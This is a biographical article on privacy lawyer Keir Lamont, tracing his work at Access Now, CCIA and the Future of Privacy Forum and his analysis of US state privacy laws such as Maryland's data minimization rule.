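# Keir Lamont, privacy lawyer and former head of US legislation at the Future of Privacy Forum

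## Education and early career: advocacy, university and trade association

Keir Lamont is an American privacy lawyer who led the US legislation team at the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a Washington think tank on data and AI policy. Before that he worked for a digital rights group, a university programme and a technology trade association. He specialises in state legislation.

That speciality matters because the United States has no general federal privacy law. Congress has passed laws for particular sectors and kinds of information, such as health and financial records, and left much of the rest to the states. Groups that often disagree about technology policy want Congress to pass a comprehensive law. Butler (2025), testifying to the Senate for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, said EPIC had been asking for one for more than 25 years. A few months earlier,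 the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association of technology companies and a former employer of Lamont's, had asked the House for a uniform national law (*House Committee Seeks to Revive Action on Federal Privacy Legislation*, 2025). Meanwhile, states have continued to pass their own laws, and CCIA counted four that had enacted comprehensive ones that year in its 2026 State Privacy Landscape Report.

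A comprehensive privacy law gives consumers rights over their personal data across most industries, while a sectoral law covers only certain ones, such as hospitals or banks. California passed the first comprehensive law, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), in 2018. Among other things, it lets people see and delete the personal information that companies hold about them. Enforcement began on 1 July 2020. Xavier Becerra, then the state's attorney general, reminded Californians to know their rights in *Attorney General Becerra Issues Statement on Day One of CCPA Enforcement* (2020).

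Two disputes come up whenever Congress tries to write a national privacy law. One is whether the law should preempt, or override, stricter state laws or set a minimum that states can add to. The other is whether to include a private right of action, which lets individuals sue a company for breaking the law instead of leaving enforcement to officials. In California, the attorney general enforces the CCPA, and individuals can sue only over security violations involving particularly sensitive information, according to Arnold & Porter's *On CCPA’s First Anniversary, California AG Details Enforcement Actions, Consumer Notice Tool* (2021).

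### Degrees and the Access Now fellowship

Lamont has a BA in political science and economics from the University of Florida and a law degree (JD) from Georgetown. Neither the Future of Privacy Forum's *Keir Lamont* nor Access Now's *Keir Lamont (Archived Bio)* gives the years of his degrees. Access Now, an international digital rights group, described him as a graduate of both universities, so he had the JD by the time he worked there.

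Before his fellowship at Access Now, he had also worked at the Institute for Public Representation, a public-interest law clinic at Georgetown, and at Common Cause, which campaigns on elections and government accountability. Access Now said the two jobs concerned emerging technologies and democratic participation, but gave no titles or dates. At Access Now he was the first Georgetown Privacy and Technology Policy Fellow. It is uncertain when the fellowship began and ended, but Access Now lists two articles under his name, dated 8 and 13 January 2016.

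Both articles respond to the San Bernardino attack of 2 December 2015, in which two people killed 14. The New York Times had reported that one of the attackers, Tashfeen Malik, had spoken openly on social media about supporting violent jihad and that visa officials had missed it. Politicians concluded that the government should read more of what people post. In *The human rights problem with social media monitoring*, Lamont answered that the story was wrong. James Comey, then director of the FBI, had called such reports a "garble", and there was no public post to find. The law also did not stop officials from looking at public posts, and federal agencies already monitored them, including in visa screening. Most police departments used social media in investigations, and some officers created fake profiles to see private material.

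He argued against more monitoring on grounds of privacy and free speech. Even public posts can reveal a great deal about a person, and location details can trace someone's daily movements and habits. He also cited a report by the writers' organization PEN American Center to argue that people censor themselves when they think the government is watching. He directed these arguments at H.R. 3654, the Combat Terrorist Use of Social Media Act, which the House had passed on 16 December. His argument about the bill itself is weaker, because the words he quoted from it call for a policy to improve the exchange of information and dialogue between government and social media companies. He inferred that the bill was meant to expand monitoring, partly from a speech by Ed Royce, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which is reasonable but not proven by the quoted text.

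The second article, *Lurkers prohibited*, presented the minimum conditions Access Now recommended for any monitoring programme. Lamont expressly declined to judge whether a given programme was justified. Under the recommendations, the government should have a specific, publicly identified purpose and should collect, analyse and keep only what that purpose requires. He cited the Department of Homeland Security as a bad example because its procedures had allowed it to retain people's comments about its own policies. He also objected to police using social media to sort people into groups such as "at-risk youths", because such labels can count against people later and the practice may disproportionately affect particular ethnic or religious groups.

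He took his legal test from the 13 International Principles on the Application of Human Rights to Communications Surveillance, which require surveillance to be the only way to achieve a legitimate aim and to be proportionate to that aim. His remaining recommendations, all procedural, were public scrutiny of the rules, a ban on fake profiles, formal training, and routine audits with published results. To support the call for training, he cited survey evidence that in 2014 only 9% of police respondents had received formal training from their agency on using social media in investigations, and that more than half the agencies had no formal process for it. He wanted Congress and the European Parliament to hold hearings, and platforms to disclose any monitoring they helped with.

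### Ohio State

Lamont's next known job was manager of the Program on Data and Governance at Ohio State University. He was leaving that job when Eggerton, in *CCIA Naming Privacy Counsel*, reported his move to CCIA in January 2019. His starting date at Ohio State is unknown.

The Program on Data and Governance is a joint initiative of Ohio State's law school and its Translational Data Analytics Institute. It studies how to govern data and new technologies so that society benefits from them while limiting the harm to privacy, cybersecurity and equality. It also holds public talks for the technology, business, law and policy communities of central Ohio. This is the programme's current description of itself, and its emphasis on AI may be newer than Lamont's time there. His own duties are harder to establish. Angie Westover-Munoz, a later manager, describes her work as connecting practitioners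 with researchers and helping to convene discussions, which gives some idea of the job but isn't evidence of what Lamont did.

### The trade association

CCIA hired Lamont as counsel for privacy, security and emerging technology. Its members included Facebook and Google, which were both in trouble with Congress over privacy at the time. Ed Black, the association's president, told Eggerton that Lamont's experience and advocacy would help on online privacy and surveillance law. On surveillance, CCIA wanted electronic data to have the same constitutional protection as papers in a filing cabinet. Lamont later wrote about both subjects for the association's blog, the Disruptive Competition Project (DisCo). DisCo's *Articles by Keir Lamont* lists at least ten pieces. He wrote them under his own name but as CCIA's lawyer, and they don't distinguish his opinions from his employer's.

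This work overlaps most directly with the Access Now articles on the topic of surveillance. In *Rightsizing U.S. Surveillance Authority*, from May 2020, Lamont discussed the USA FREEDOM Act, the 2015 law that ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which Edward Snowden had exposed. Some of the surveillance powers under the law had lapsed that March. The House had voted 278 to 136 for H.R. 6172, a bill to renew them with new limits, and the Senate was about to take it up.

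Lamont supported the limits. The bill would abolish the bulk collection programme's successor, which had cost over $100 million and produced unique intelligence only twice. Investigators could no longer use orders for "business records" to obtain location data that would need a warrant in a criminal case. The government would have 180 days to review important opinions of the FISA Court, which approves intelligence surveillance, for public release. Independent advocates would take part in more of that court's cases. Lamont wanted them there because an inspector general had audited 29 FBI applications to the court and found documentation missing for four and apparent errors or poorly supported facts in all of the other 25.

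Much of this carries over from 2016, including the concern about location data and the demand for narrow, publicly known powers. But at Access Now he had relied heavily on international human rights law, while at CCIA he argued from American statutes, a Supreme Court decision on phone location records, and the programme's cost and intelligence value. The overlap is weak evidence of personal conviction, because his two employers agreed on this subject. Lamont pointed out that civil liberties groups and the technology industry had both endorsed the 2015 act, and Access Now recalled its own praise for it in *A new call for U.S. surveillance reform*.

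Lamont returned to the speech argument in October 2020, in *New Look ‘EARN IT’ Act Poses Same Threats to Online Safety*. The EARN IT bill was meant to make online services do more against child sexual abuse material. It would have removed part of their protection under Section 230, the federal law that shields services from liability for what their users post, and exposed them to claims under state law. Lamont expected companies to delete lawful speech and avoid strong encryption for fear of liability. An amendment provided that liability should not arise because a service used encryption, but he thought companies would face long litigation over the meaning of "because".

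Federal law already required companies to report the abuse material they found, and they reported millions of pieces a year, but they searched for it voluntarily. He also objected that if state laws in effect forced companies to search, courts might treat them as agents of the government, apply the constitutional rules on warrants, and throw out the evidence.

Lamont's job also covered consumer privacy. On 30 June 2020, the day before California began enforcing the CCPA, he drew lessons from the law in *Landmark CCPA Becomes Enforceable*. He accepted its aims, writing that people want and deserve protection for their personal information, but he criticized the process. Legislators had rushed the bill through, partly to head off a ballot initiative, then amended it several times. The attorney general had issued three versions of the regulations, and even the last was not yet legally final.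 Companies had to comply with a statute of over 10,000 words and a further 11,000 words of proposed rules. A clause on when an internet address counts as personal information was added in the second version and removed in the third. The European Union, by contrast, had given companies two years between adopting its data protection regulation and enforcing it.

He concluded from this that privacy law works best at the national level, that elected legislators should settle the hard definitions themselves, and that regulators should have authority only over specific technical questions. For instance, he objected to the attorney general's requirement that companies honour privacy signals sent automatically by a user's software, because he could not find that requirement in the statute or its legislative history.

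He also distrusted private lawsuits. The CCPA allows up to $750 in statutory damages over data breaches, and he reported that plaintiffs were already citing the act in cases unrelated to breaches or suing without first giving the company a chance to fix the problem. His evidence was early, since the act had been in effect for six months and he pointed to suits people had filed, not to any they had won. A court can dismiss a claim that goes beyond the statute, but the company still pays to defend it.

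Lamont preferred enforcement by a "fully resourced and staffed" regulator. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, doubts that such a regulator will be available when needed. Writing about a different bill, the ACCESS Act of 2021, it argued that the Federal Trade Commission was already overtaxed, might be unable to take on the largest corporations, and could fall under the influence of the companies it regulates. Much of the disagreement is about whether legislatures will fund the agency Lamont had in mind.

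By January 2021, Lamont thought a federal law was within reach. In *Positioned for Progress*, he compared the leading Republican and Democratic bills in the Senate and found them similar on consumer rights, company obligations and the role of the Federal Trade Commission. The parties still disagreed about preemption and the private right of action. Lamont suggested leaving those issues for later because, in his view, people had been arguing about them in the abstract and would probably disagree less once there was a text with strong rights and strong public enforcement.

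He was about half right. In the same Congress, a House committee approved a compromise bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, by 53 to 2. But CIPL, a privacy think tank, found that members of the next Congress were still divided over preemption and private lawsuits and had not yet introduced a new bill.

In June 2021, Lamont again criticized a bill as unfinished, this time the ACCESS Act, in *Tech Regulatory Overhaul Series*. The bill would have required the largest platforms to build systems for moving users' data to competitors and for working with rival services. He agreed that this could help users switch and promote competition. But the bill did not define "interoperability", and it gave the Federal Trade Commission 180 days to work out the technical standards. Its sponsors also had not decided how a company should verify who was asking for data, or whose consent it needed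 when the data concerned several people. Lamont also raised serious privacy and security objections, though these suited an association whose members included Facebook and Google.

CCIA preferred clear federal privacy standards to a patchwork of different state rules. It repeated this position in July 2021, when Colorado became the third state with a comprehensive privacy law, while welcoming the new protections. The CCIA (2021) statement quotes Alyssa Doom, its state policy director, and does not mention Lamont. A year later, with a federal bill under discussion, CCIA (2022) warned Congress against "a patchwork quilt of state regulations and regulators". Lamont had made a similar argument under his own name in the CCPA article. It is unclear exactly when he left CCIA for FPF, but his article on the ACCESS Act, dated 17 June 2021, is first in the list of his work on CCIA's blog.

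## Work at the Future of Privacy Forum and as a commentator

Lamont joined the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) as a lawyer on its US legislation team and later led the team. The dates of his promotions are approximate. He was still writing for CCIA in June 2021, and a year later he was appearing at conferences as senior counsel at FPF. In December 2024 he joked on Bluesky, where his display name is Björn O'Connor-López, that he was about to survive a fourth straight year without making a legislative prediction. That would fit a start in the second half of 2021.

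Lamont was director for US legislation by late January 2024, when he explained Utah's privacy law in The Record's *In patchwork of state privacy legislation, tech lobby sees a single battlefield*. He still had that title in April. That autumn, Zweifel-Keegan called him senior director in *A view from DC*, a regular column from IAPP, the main professional association for people who work in privacy and AI governance. IAPP's profile of Lamont gives both titles, presumably because nobody updated the biography.

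### What the legislation team does

The Future of Privacy Forum's US legislation team follows comprehensive privacy laws, laws on particular sectors or practices (such as health data or automated decision-making), and laws on children's privacy and online safety. Bills often involve more than one of these areas. For example, a children's safety law may depend on checking ages with biometric data, which other privacy laws restrict. The team tracks new bills, compares them with existing laws and works out what companies would have to do to comply.

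In a February 2025 chart, Lamont and two colleagues, Jordan Francis and Bailey Sanchez, compared New York's Health Information Privacy Act, which the state legislature had just passed, with Washington State's My Health My Data Act and the health provisions in Connecticut's privacy law. Lamont had already pointed out on Bluesky in January that the New York bill contained an unusual requirement. After someone registered for a service, the company would have to wait 24 hours before it could get valid permission to use that person's health data for any purpose the bill did not exempt.

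The team also writes longer papers, such as *Data Minimization's Substantive Turn*, in which Francis (2025) thanked Lamont for his contributions. The paper covers data minimization rules, which limit how much personal data a company may collect or use. Francis sorted the states' rules by type, gave the arguments of privacy advocates and their critics, and ended with several ways a legislature could write such a rule, but did not say whether legislatures should adopt one. In his view, the real disagreement is over how valuable different uses of data are to society, which reading the statute can't settle.

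Some of the Future of Privacy Forum's work goes directly to officials. Lamont's posts for the organization include comments on rules proposed by the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), which writes and enforces regulations under the state's privacy law. His colleague Tatiana Rice sent Connecticut's legislature comments on an AI bill in February 2024. The organization said in its *2024 Annual Report* (2026) that its legislative experts were also available to testify.

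FPF says it "does not typically support or oppose particular bills", but it has taken some policy positions. In June 2019, before Lamont arrived, it wrote to New York's legislature in support of a well-crafted moratorium on facial recognition for security in public schools. A month later its chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, called for the Federal Trade Commission to have stronger powers to fine companies. In its annual report, FPF describes itself as a voice for "balanced, technology-optimistic policy".

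Under the policy, Lamont mostly explained at FPF what a law would require and where it would be hard to apply, whereas at CCIA he could argue for a surveillance bill or against the EARN IT Act. His own preferences in these years therefore show mainly in what he chose to praise or question.

### Funding and criticism

FPF is a nonprofit that depends heavily on its members, of which it had more than 220 in 2024. Its membership page lists a minimum fee of $25,000, or $10,000 for start-ups and nonprofits. The $25,000 level includes a seat on the advisory board, access to working groups, and detailed tracking of state and federal privacy legislation. Members who pay $50,000 can also occasionally consult FPF staff about their internal programmes or products, and those who pay $100,000 or more receive strategic guidance on public policy from FPF's leaders. Lamont's team handled the legislative tracking,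 so its work was part of what members paid for.

Other money comes from foundations and the federal government. The Gates Foundation and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative support FPF's work on young people and education. The Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation fund a research network on sharing and analysing data without exposing personal information. FPF also has an unstated share in a five-year, $90 million education research project that the National Science Foundation is funding.

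Polonetsky said in February 2025 that over 90% of the Future of Privacy Forum's funding came from the private sector. A fuller breakdown is harder to find. FPF's *2021 Annual Report* (2022) had separate sections on supporters and finances, but the contents page of the 2024 report lists neither, though FPF's website has a page for its members.

The critics who caused FPF the most trouble in early 2025 complained that it was encouraging states to regulate AI. The opposite worry is also obvious, since companies are paying for FPF's analysis of the laws that regulate them.

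They objected to the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, which FPF convened to help state lawmakers learn about AI and coordinate their policies. By October 2024 it had over 200 lawmakers from more than 45 states. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator from Connecticut, chaired a steering committee that included Republicans from Alaska, Florida and Texas. Outside experts could attend some meetings, but the rest were only for lawmakers and their staff. Rice, then the deputy director for US legislation, spoke for FPF about the group.

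Several members introduced AI bills, and free-market groups blamed FPF for them. According to *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants for ‘hiding’ work*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, the bills generally required companies that used AI to assess it for bias and discrimination, which critics thought would slow innovation. Consumer groups disliked the bills too, because companies could avoid the requirements by having a person review the AI's output, and that person might approve everything. On 24 January 2025, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute challenged Polonetsky on social media about FPF's part in promoting the legislation. Polonetsky replied that FPF was a "neutral facilitator".

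A month later Polonetsky gave a fuller answer and withdrew FPF from the group. In a statement that FPF added to its *FPF no longer coordinates the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group* (2024), he wrote that lawmakers had set the agenda and that no government grant had paid for the group or for any other work on state legislation. He also denied that FPF wanted to bring European-style regulation to the states. He said FPF was leaving because misunderstandings about the group could damage FPF's non-partisan reputation.

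On 7 April, Ted Cruz (2025), the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Polonetsky demanding documents, the names of any registered lobbyists, and a list of the web pages FPF had changed since the November election. Cruz argued that an organization can bring people together and still have a point of view, and he pointed to comments FPF had sent to six federal bodies about AI and related rules. He was right about that, and FPF describes its own view as technology-optimistic.

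Cruz's best-documented charge was about FPF's website. In February 2024 FPF had announced its two federal research grants as a way to advance President Biden's executive order on AI. After President Trump rescinded the order and told agencies to end "equity-related" grants, FPF retitled the announcement and removed its references to equity. Cruz cited an archived copy of the original. This is good evidence that FPF changed how it presented the grants, but it does little to show whether the grants paid for work in the states. In the letter, Cruz only asked how far the money had influenced that work. The Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, treated it as a fact that FPF had used grant money to promote state AI laws.

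The committee also called FPF a "key player" in creating a Texas AI bill. Polonetsky had already denied any role in it and said the sponsor, Giovanni Capriglione, worked on it with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative group. Capriglione sat on the working group's steering committee, so he could have picked up ideas there without FPF drafting anything for him. Cruz did not name Lamont in the letter, although part of the dispute concerned work that Lamont's deputy director had presented in public.

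### The Patchwork Dispatch

Lamont wrote The Patchwork Dispatch, a LinkedIn newsletter about the patchwork of state laws. Every two weeks he chose the five most important recent developments in legislation, regulation and enforcement from around the country. Between 27 December 2024 and 4 April 2025 he announced eight issues on Bluesky, each 14 days after the last.

It is unclear when the newsletter began or how many people read it. He was using a version of the name by 2022, when he gave a conference talk called "Patchwork Dispatches". The newsletter seems to be written for people who have to comply with these laws or advise those who do. On 24 January 2025, for instance, he covered the compliance problems that New York's health privacy bill would create.

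Lamont titled each issue of the newsletter "State Privacy & AI News" from December 2024 to 21 February 2025. From 7 March he titled it "State Privacy News" and removed AI from the standard description. The change came within two weeks of FPF's withdrawal from the AI working group. This may be a coincidence, and Lamont gave no reason for the change in his posts. He continued to cover AI, and promoted the 4 April issue by saying that a California agency's meeting that day could be among the year's most significant events for AI governance in the United States.

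Between issues he posted quicker notes on Bluesky, such as counts of new comprehensive privacy bills as states introduced them. These posts are less guarded than his work for FPF. In June 2025 he remarked on the "fascinating gap" between how California's policymakers and the legislature's professional staff talk about the state's privacy law. The policymakers call it the strongest in the nation, but he did not say how the staff describe it.

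### Talks and press quotations

Most of Lamont's recorded talks were for privacy professionals. IAPP's *Keir Lamont, CIPP/US* lists sessions at its conferences and local meetings from 2022 to 2025, many of which covered the privacy laws states had passed and what might come next. He also spoke about American developments to a European audience at IAPP's data protection congress in 2022. At IAPP's Global Privacy Summit, he spoke about the obstacles to a federal privacy law in 2024 and helped teach a "crash course" on state privacy in 2025.

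Lamont took part in a session on future AI laws in 2022, before most states had paid the subject much attention. In 2023, he moderated a conversation with Maroney at IAPP's AI governance conference about how states should approach AI. Maroney later chaired the working group's steering committee and became a founding member of the leadership council for FPF's AI centre. In March 2024, Lamont spoke in Denver about Colorado's plans for privacy and AI legislation, two months before the state enacted its AI law.

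While he was senior counsel, he also appeared on a podcast from the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal organization. In one episode, he, Daniel Castro and Jennifer Huddleston discussed where state privacy legislation would go after California and Virginia. In another, he and Huddleston discussed private rights of action with Andrew Kingman. Kingman has represented the State Privacy and Security Coalition, an industry group that lobbies states to keep private lawsuits out of their privacy laws. Lamont had criticized such lawsuits when he worked for CCIA.

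On 29 April 2025 he was the guest in a webinar on "The State Privacy Law Multiverse" given by Daniel Solove, a law professor who writes widely on privacy.

Reporters asked Lamont to explain what privacy laws contained. The Record spoke to him in January 2024 for an article on how technology companies push weak model bills from state to state. He said Utah's law gave people no right to correct wrong information about themselves or to opt out of significant decisions based on profiling. It also did not require companies to get opt-in consent to handle sensitive data, and it had none of the usual limits on collecting data or reusing it for new purposes. Advocates in the article, not Lamont, called the law weak. In March 2025 Lamont reported on Bluesky that Utah's legislature had voted to add a right to correct, one of the rights he had said was missing.

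In April 2024, StateScoop's *The American Privacy Rights Act could undercut state privacy efforts* quoted Lamont on the new draft bill in Congress. He called the data minimization standard its "primary innovation and strongest attribute". He explained that the standard would limit what data companies could collect and what they could do with it, and rely less on asking each person to opt in or out.

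He also told StateScoop that a single federal law could make it easier for people to understand their rights and for organizations to build compliance programmes than many separate state laws do. He had argued much the same at CCIA in 2020, and the position suits FPF's members. Rice told Fox News that October that businesses were worried about a patchwork of state laws. In the StateScoop article, Geoffrey Manne of the International Center for Law and Economics took the opposing view that the variety was useful, because consumers and businesses face different risks and want different things. He proposed letting each company choose which state's privacy law it would follow.

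### Departure

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) now says that Lamont "was" its senior director for US legislation. Its *Staff* list gives that title to Rice and no longer includes Lamont. The latest dated evidence of Lamont in the job is Solove's April 2025 webinar, which Solove advertised with Lamont's FPF affiliation. Francis thanked Lamont in the data minimization paper that June, but the acknowledgement doesn't show whether he was still at FPF.

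One version of IAPP's *Keir Lamont, CIPP/US* lists him as a speaker on an October 2025 panel about privacy enforcement in Texas. The published agenda, IAPP's *Texas as America's New Privacy Watchdog* (2025), names three other speakers but not him. He may have withdrawn because he had changed jobs, or for an unrelated reason. The date he left the Forum and any later job are undocumented.

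## Analysis of state consumer privacy laws

In a January 2025 interview for Tech Policy Press, *What to Watch on US State Tech Policy in 2025* (Hendrix, 2025), Lamont explained how state privacy laws had come to look so alike and why Maryland's might be different. Hendrix interviewed him together with Caitriona Fitzgerald, deputy director of EPIC, and Scott Babwah Brennen, who runs a technology policy centre at New York University.

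### The Washington model

Other states mostly did not copy California's privacy law, the CCPA. Lamont attributed this to the law's origin in two ballot initiatives. He said a very small group of people wrote it, largely outside the usual legislative process, and parts of it did not match the concepts that privacy laws internationally were coming to share. The next 18 states mostly used the structure of the Washington Privacy Act, a bill that Washington State's legislators reworked over several sessions but never passed. Lamont said the bill was quite narrow at first and improved as a large community of civil society groups in the state worked on it.

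Laws that follow the Washington model give people much the same rights. *New State Privacy Rules Require Businesses to Assess High-Risk Activities* (Charfoos, Reed and Berkowitz, 2026) lists the same rights for all four states that passed comprehensive laws in 2026. People can see, correct, delete and transfer their data. They can also opt out of its sale, of targeted advertising, and of profiling that leads to significant decisions about them.

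Fitzgerald gave a more practical reason why states look to models other than California's, which is that the attorney general's office in a state like Vermont or Maine can't enforce as much as California can with its own privacy agency. She also gave a less flattering account of the Washington bill's history. In June 2026 she told a House subcommittee that "tech giants" had written the original draft and, after it failed in Washington, took it to Virginia and then other states, according to StateScoop's *House subcommittee splits on SECURE Data Act that preempts state privacy laws* (2026). This is compatible with Lamont's description of a narrow first version. They differ more over how much the later work improved it, since Fitzgerald thinks the resulting state laws are far too weak.

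Lamont had earlier thought that the similarity of state laws should ease worries about a patchwork of inconsistent rules. IAPP's *The year that was in state data privacy* (2023), which his IAPP profile lists among his contributions, mainly argued that states were settling on one approach. Seven states passed comprehensive laws in 2023, up from about one a year, and all seven laws derived from Washington's bill. Bills modeled on the CCPA, European law or the 2022 federal bill had little success. Delaware's and Oregon's laws were the broadest of the seven and Iowa's and Tennessee's the narrowest, but all shared key definitions and an overall structure.

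A year later he was less reassuring. He and David Stauss, a privacy lawyer at Husch Blackwell, wrote in IAPP's *Retrospective* (2024) that people might look back on 2024 as the end of the "Pax-Washingtonia" era, a phrase that Bracy credits to Lamont in *2024 in US state privacy law* (2024). They warned that compatible state laws could be giving way to incompatible ones. Maryland had departed from the model in several ways, and Maine and Vermont had tried to. Opinion of Connecticut's law, one of the stronger versions of the model, had also changed quickly. Consumer Reports praised it in 2022, but by 2024 the legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog were calling it a "mockery of the rule of law".

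The laws that states passed in 2024 are weaker evidence for the end of an era. Kentucky, Nebraska and New Hampshire nearly copied existing laws, and Minnesota, New Jersey and Rhode Island built on the model with some changes. Of the seven new laws, only Maryland's departed seriously from the model.

### Maryland's data minimization rule

Under most comprehensive laws, how much data a company may collect depends on the purposes it states. Colorado's law, for example, limits collection to what is reasonably necessary for those purposes. Consumer advocates object that a company can satisfy such a rule by listing broad purposes in a dense privacy notice.

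The Maryland Online Data Privacy Act of 2024 allows a company to collect only the personal data that is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide a product or service the consumer requested. This general rule covers only collection, as the privacy law blog Byte Back pointed out, and does not address what the company may do with the data afterwards.

Maryland has a tighter rule for sensitive data, which includes biometric data, health data, precise location, and information such as a person's religion or immigration status. A company may collect, process or share sensitive data only when "strictly necessary" for the requested product or service, and may not sell it at all. Most laws on the Washington model let a company use sensitive data if the consumer consents.

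Lamont called Maryland's law "potentially paradigm-shifting", but he had already listed several unsettled points in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Five Big Questions (and Zero Predictions) for the U.S. State Privacy Landscape* (2024). He asked what data a service would "reasonably" but not "strictly" need, and whether a company that collects data because a service requires it can then use that data for something else. He also asked whether a use of data becomes a "requested" service once a person consents to it, and whether a company could avoid the limit by defining its service conveniently, for instance as photo hosting that makes money from selling data.

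The law has since taken effect, on 1 October 2025, and from 1 April 2026 it applies to what companies do with data, according to Manatt's *Now in Effect*. *Data Privacy in Maryland*, guidance from the Maryland Office of the Attorney General, says a business can work out what is reasonably necessary from how a reasonable consumer would expect it to use the data. That makes the photo hosting argument difficult, at least if users wouldn't expect the sales. The guidance doesn't explain how much more "strictly necessary" requires.

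Morgan Lewis' *Contextualizing Maryland's New Data Privacy Act* (2025) interprets the general limit as applying even if the consumer has consented to more. Bloomberg Government's *Maryland Privacy Crackdown Raises Bar for Disclosure Compliance* likewise interprets the ban on selling sensitive data as applying even with consent, but adds that enforcement will probably decide how far the law's stricter provisions reach.

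### A fitness app under two laws

Suppose a running app uses GPS to map people's routes, and its developer wants to sell the location data to an advertising firm. Under a law like Connecticut's, as it stood when Lamont was speaking, precise location is sensitive data, so the developer has to ask for opt-in consent. Data minimization does little to prevent the sale, because the developer can state advertising as one of its purposes. If the runner agrees, the developer can sell the data until the runner withdraws consent or opts out.

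In Maryland the company can still collect location data to draw the map, because the runner asked for the map, but it can't sell the data even if the runner consents. What counts as a sale is somewhat arguable. The amended House bill in the Maryland General Assembly's *Maryland Online Data Privacy Act of 2024* (2024) excluded disclosures the consumer directs the company to make. This would sensibly cover a runner who sends routes to a coach, but a company might try to present an ordinary consent box as a direction.

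The company could also keep the data and use it to show advertisements for nearby shoe shops. This avoids a sale, but the use must still be strictly necessary for the service, and advertisements are probably not necessary for mapping a run. Tracking runners all day to detect when a run begins is a closer case. It may be reasonably necessary for automatic recording, but perhaps not strictly necessary if the runner could press a button. The runner's email address is not sensitive data, so the general rule applies. The company can collect it to manage the account, and the rule does not clearly stop the company from reusing it for marketing.

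Fitzgerald thought data minimization was a big shift because it starts to move the burden of protecting privacy from the individual to the company. With the running app, for example, the runner in Connecticut had to notice the request and refuse it, while in Maryland the company has to design the app so that the sale never happens.

Brennen was less sure that Maryland had changed so much. He noted that its law still followed the Washington model and had no private right of action, and asked whether data minimization outweighed what was missing. Lamont agreed that the structure was very similar, down to the order of the sections, but said some requirements potentially went much further than other states'. Fitzgerald explained that the similarity was partly a tactic. Legislators did not want to stray far from a model that so many states had used, so Maryland kept the familiar structure and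 added protections from the 2022 federal bill.

Brennen's objection is still somewhat persuasive because the most important words in Maryland's law are vague, and only the attorney general can bring cases to establish what they mean.

### Private lawsuits

Lamont had discussed private rights of action at length in a September 2022 Federalist Society webinar, the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Deep Dive Episode 237*. He said FPF had no single answer on whether a privacy law should include one, but that the choice should not be all-or-nothing. This position was more open than the one he had taken at CCIA, where he had mostly warned about lawsuits.

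Lamont's main example was the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a compromise bill that had cleared a House committee that summer. It would have let people sue, but only in federal court and only starting two years after the law took effect. In many cases they would first have needed to notify regulators and the company and give the company a chance to fix the problem. The bill also ruled out statutory damages (fixed sums that don't depend on proving a loss) for procedural violations, and it protected certain very small companies. Lamont said the two committee votes against the bill had nothing to do with these provisions. He called a federal privacy law "sorely needed" and doubted that Congress could pass one if opponents of private lawsuits kept rejecting every version.

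Andrew Kingman, the industry representative on the panel, argued that the states had reached the opposite consensus. None of the five comprehensive laws enacted by then let people sue over privacy violations in general. He cited the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act as a warning. The 2008 law lets people sue over the handling of data such as fingerprints and face scans, and he counted over 1,000 class actions in five years. People often received less than $100 each, and some companies stopped offering security services in Illinois.

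Lamont agreed that hardly anyone outside the plaintiffs' bar would say Illinois's biometric privacy law was working ideally. But it had led to a major settlement with Clearview AI, a facial recognition company whose practices many people found extremely objectionable. Texas and Washington State had biometric laws that didn't allow private lawsuits, and he knew of only one enforcement action under either. He argued that scanning people's faces without their knowledge could clearly harm them even if they lost no money.

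Kingman replied that attorneys general often investigate in confidence, so public cases are a poor measure of their work. This is a good reply, and later events in Texas strengthen it. By January 2025 Lamont himself was describing Texas as one of the most active enforcers of privacy law. He and Stauss had concluded in the 2024 IAPP article that a regulator's capacity and interest matter at least as much as the text of the law.

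Lamont and Kingman agreed on the need for careful drafting. Lamont had complained in 2020 that plaintiffs were stretching the CCPA's narrow right to sue, and he now estimated that dozens, if not hundreds, of lawsuits had cited the act. The states have since stayed close to Kingman's position. Vermont's governor vetoed a privacy bill in 2024, mainly because it included a limited private right of action. Charfoos and colleagues found no such right in Vermont's 2026 law or in the three other state laws from that year.

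### The five questions for 2025

Lamont published his *Five Big Questions* article in December 2024. He made no predictions in it, but readers can check what happened to the issues he chose.

Lamont asked whether states would reach a new consensus on data minimization and whether it would change anything. They have not reached one. Francis and Stauss (2025), in *Retrospective*, expected 2025 to be the first year since 2020 without a new comprehensive law, and it was. Lamont's former colleagues at the Future of Privacy Forum wrote in *Five Big Questions (and Zero Predictions)* (2025) that bills were still pending in Vermont, Maine and Massachusetts, and that many drew heavily on Maryland's rule. Concord (2026) reported that Maine's bill failed in its final vote in April 2026. Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont passed laws that year, but Morgan Lewis' *New US State Consumer Privacy Laws*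 (2026) describes all four as largely "Virginia-style", so the Pax Washingtonia had not ended.

Bans on selling sensitive data have spread faster. Oregon banned the sale of precise location data in 2025, and Virginia and Connecticut followed in 2026. New Jersey has banned the sale of all sensitive data since 30 June 2026, according to Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026). Connecticut's ban took effect on 1 October 2026, so the running app's company can no longer sell its location data there either.

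Lamont also asked whether data brokers, companies that trade in personal data, would face renewed scrutiny. He had been surprised that no new state passed a data broker law in 2024. Connecticut and New Jersey both passed one in 2026. Connecticut will require brokers to register from January 2027 and, from October 2028, to check a central system for deletion requests at least every 45 days. New Jersey will charge registration fees of up to $1.5 million and will also require registration from businesses that sell their own customers' data to brokers. Vermont, which already had a registry, added a $20,000 bond requirement.

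Lamont expected companies to keep challenging children's online safety laws in court, but thought they might wait and contest particular applications of a law. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, a case about content moderation, several Supreme Court justices had disapproved of a broad challenge to laws that no one had yet enforced. He was right that the challenges would continue, but in at least one prominent case the plaintiffs did not wait. In late 2025, plaintiffs in two lawsuits asked courts to block a Texas law on age checks in app stores before it took effect.

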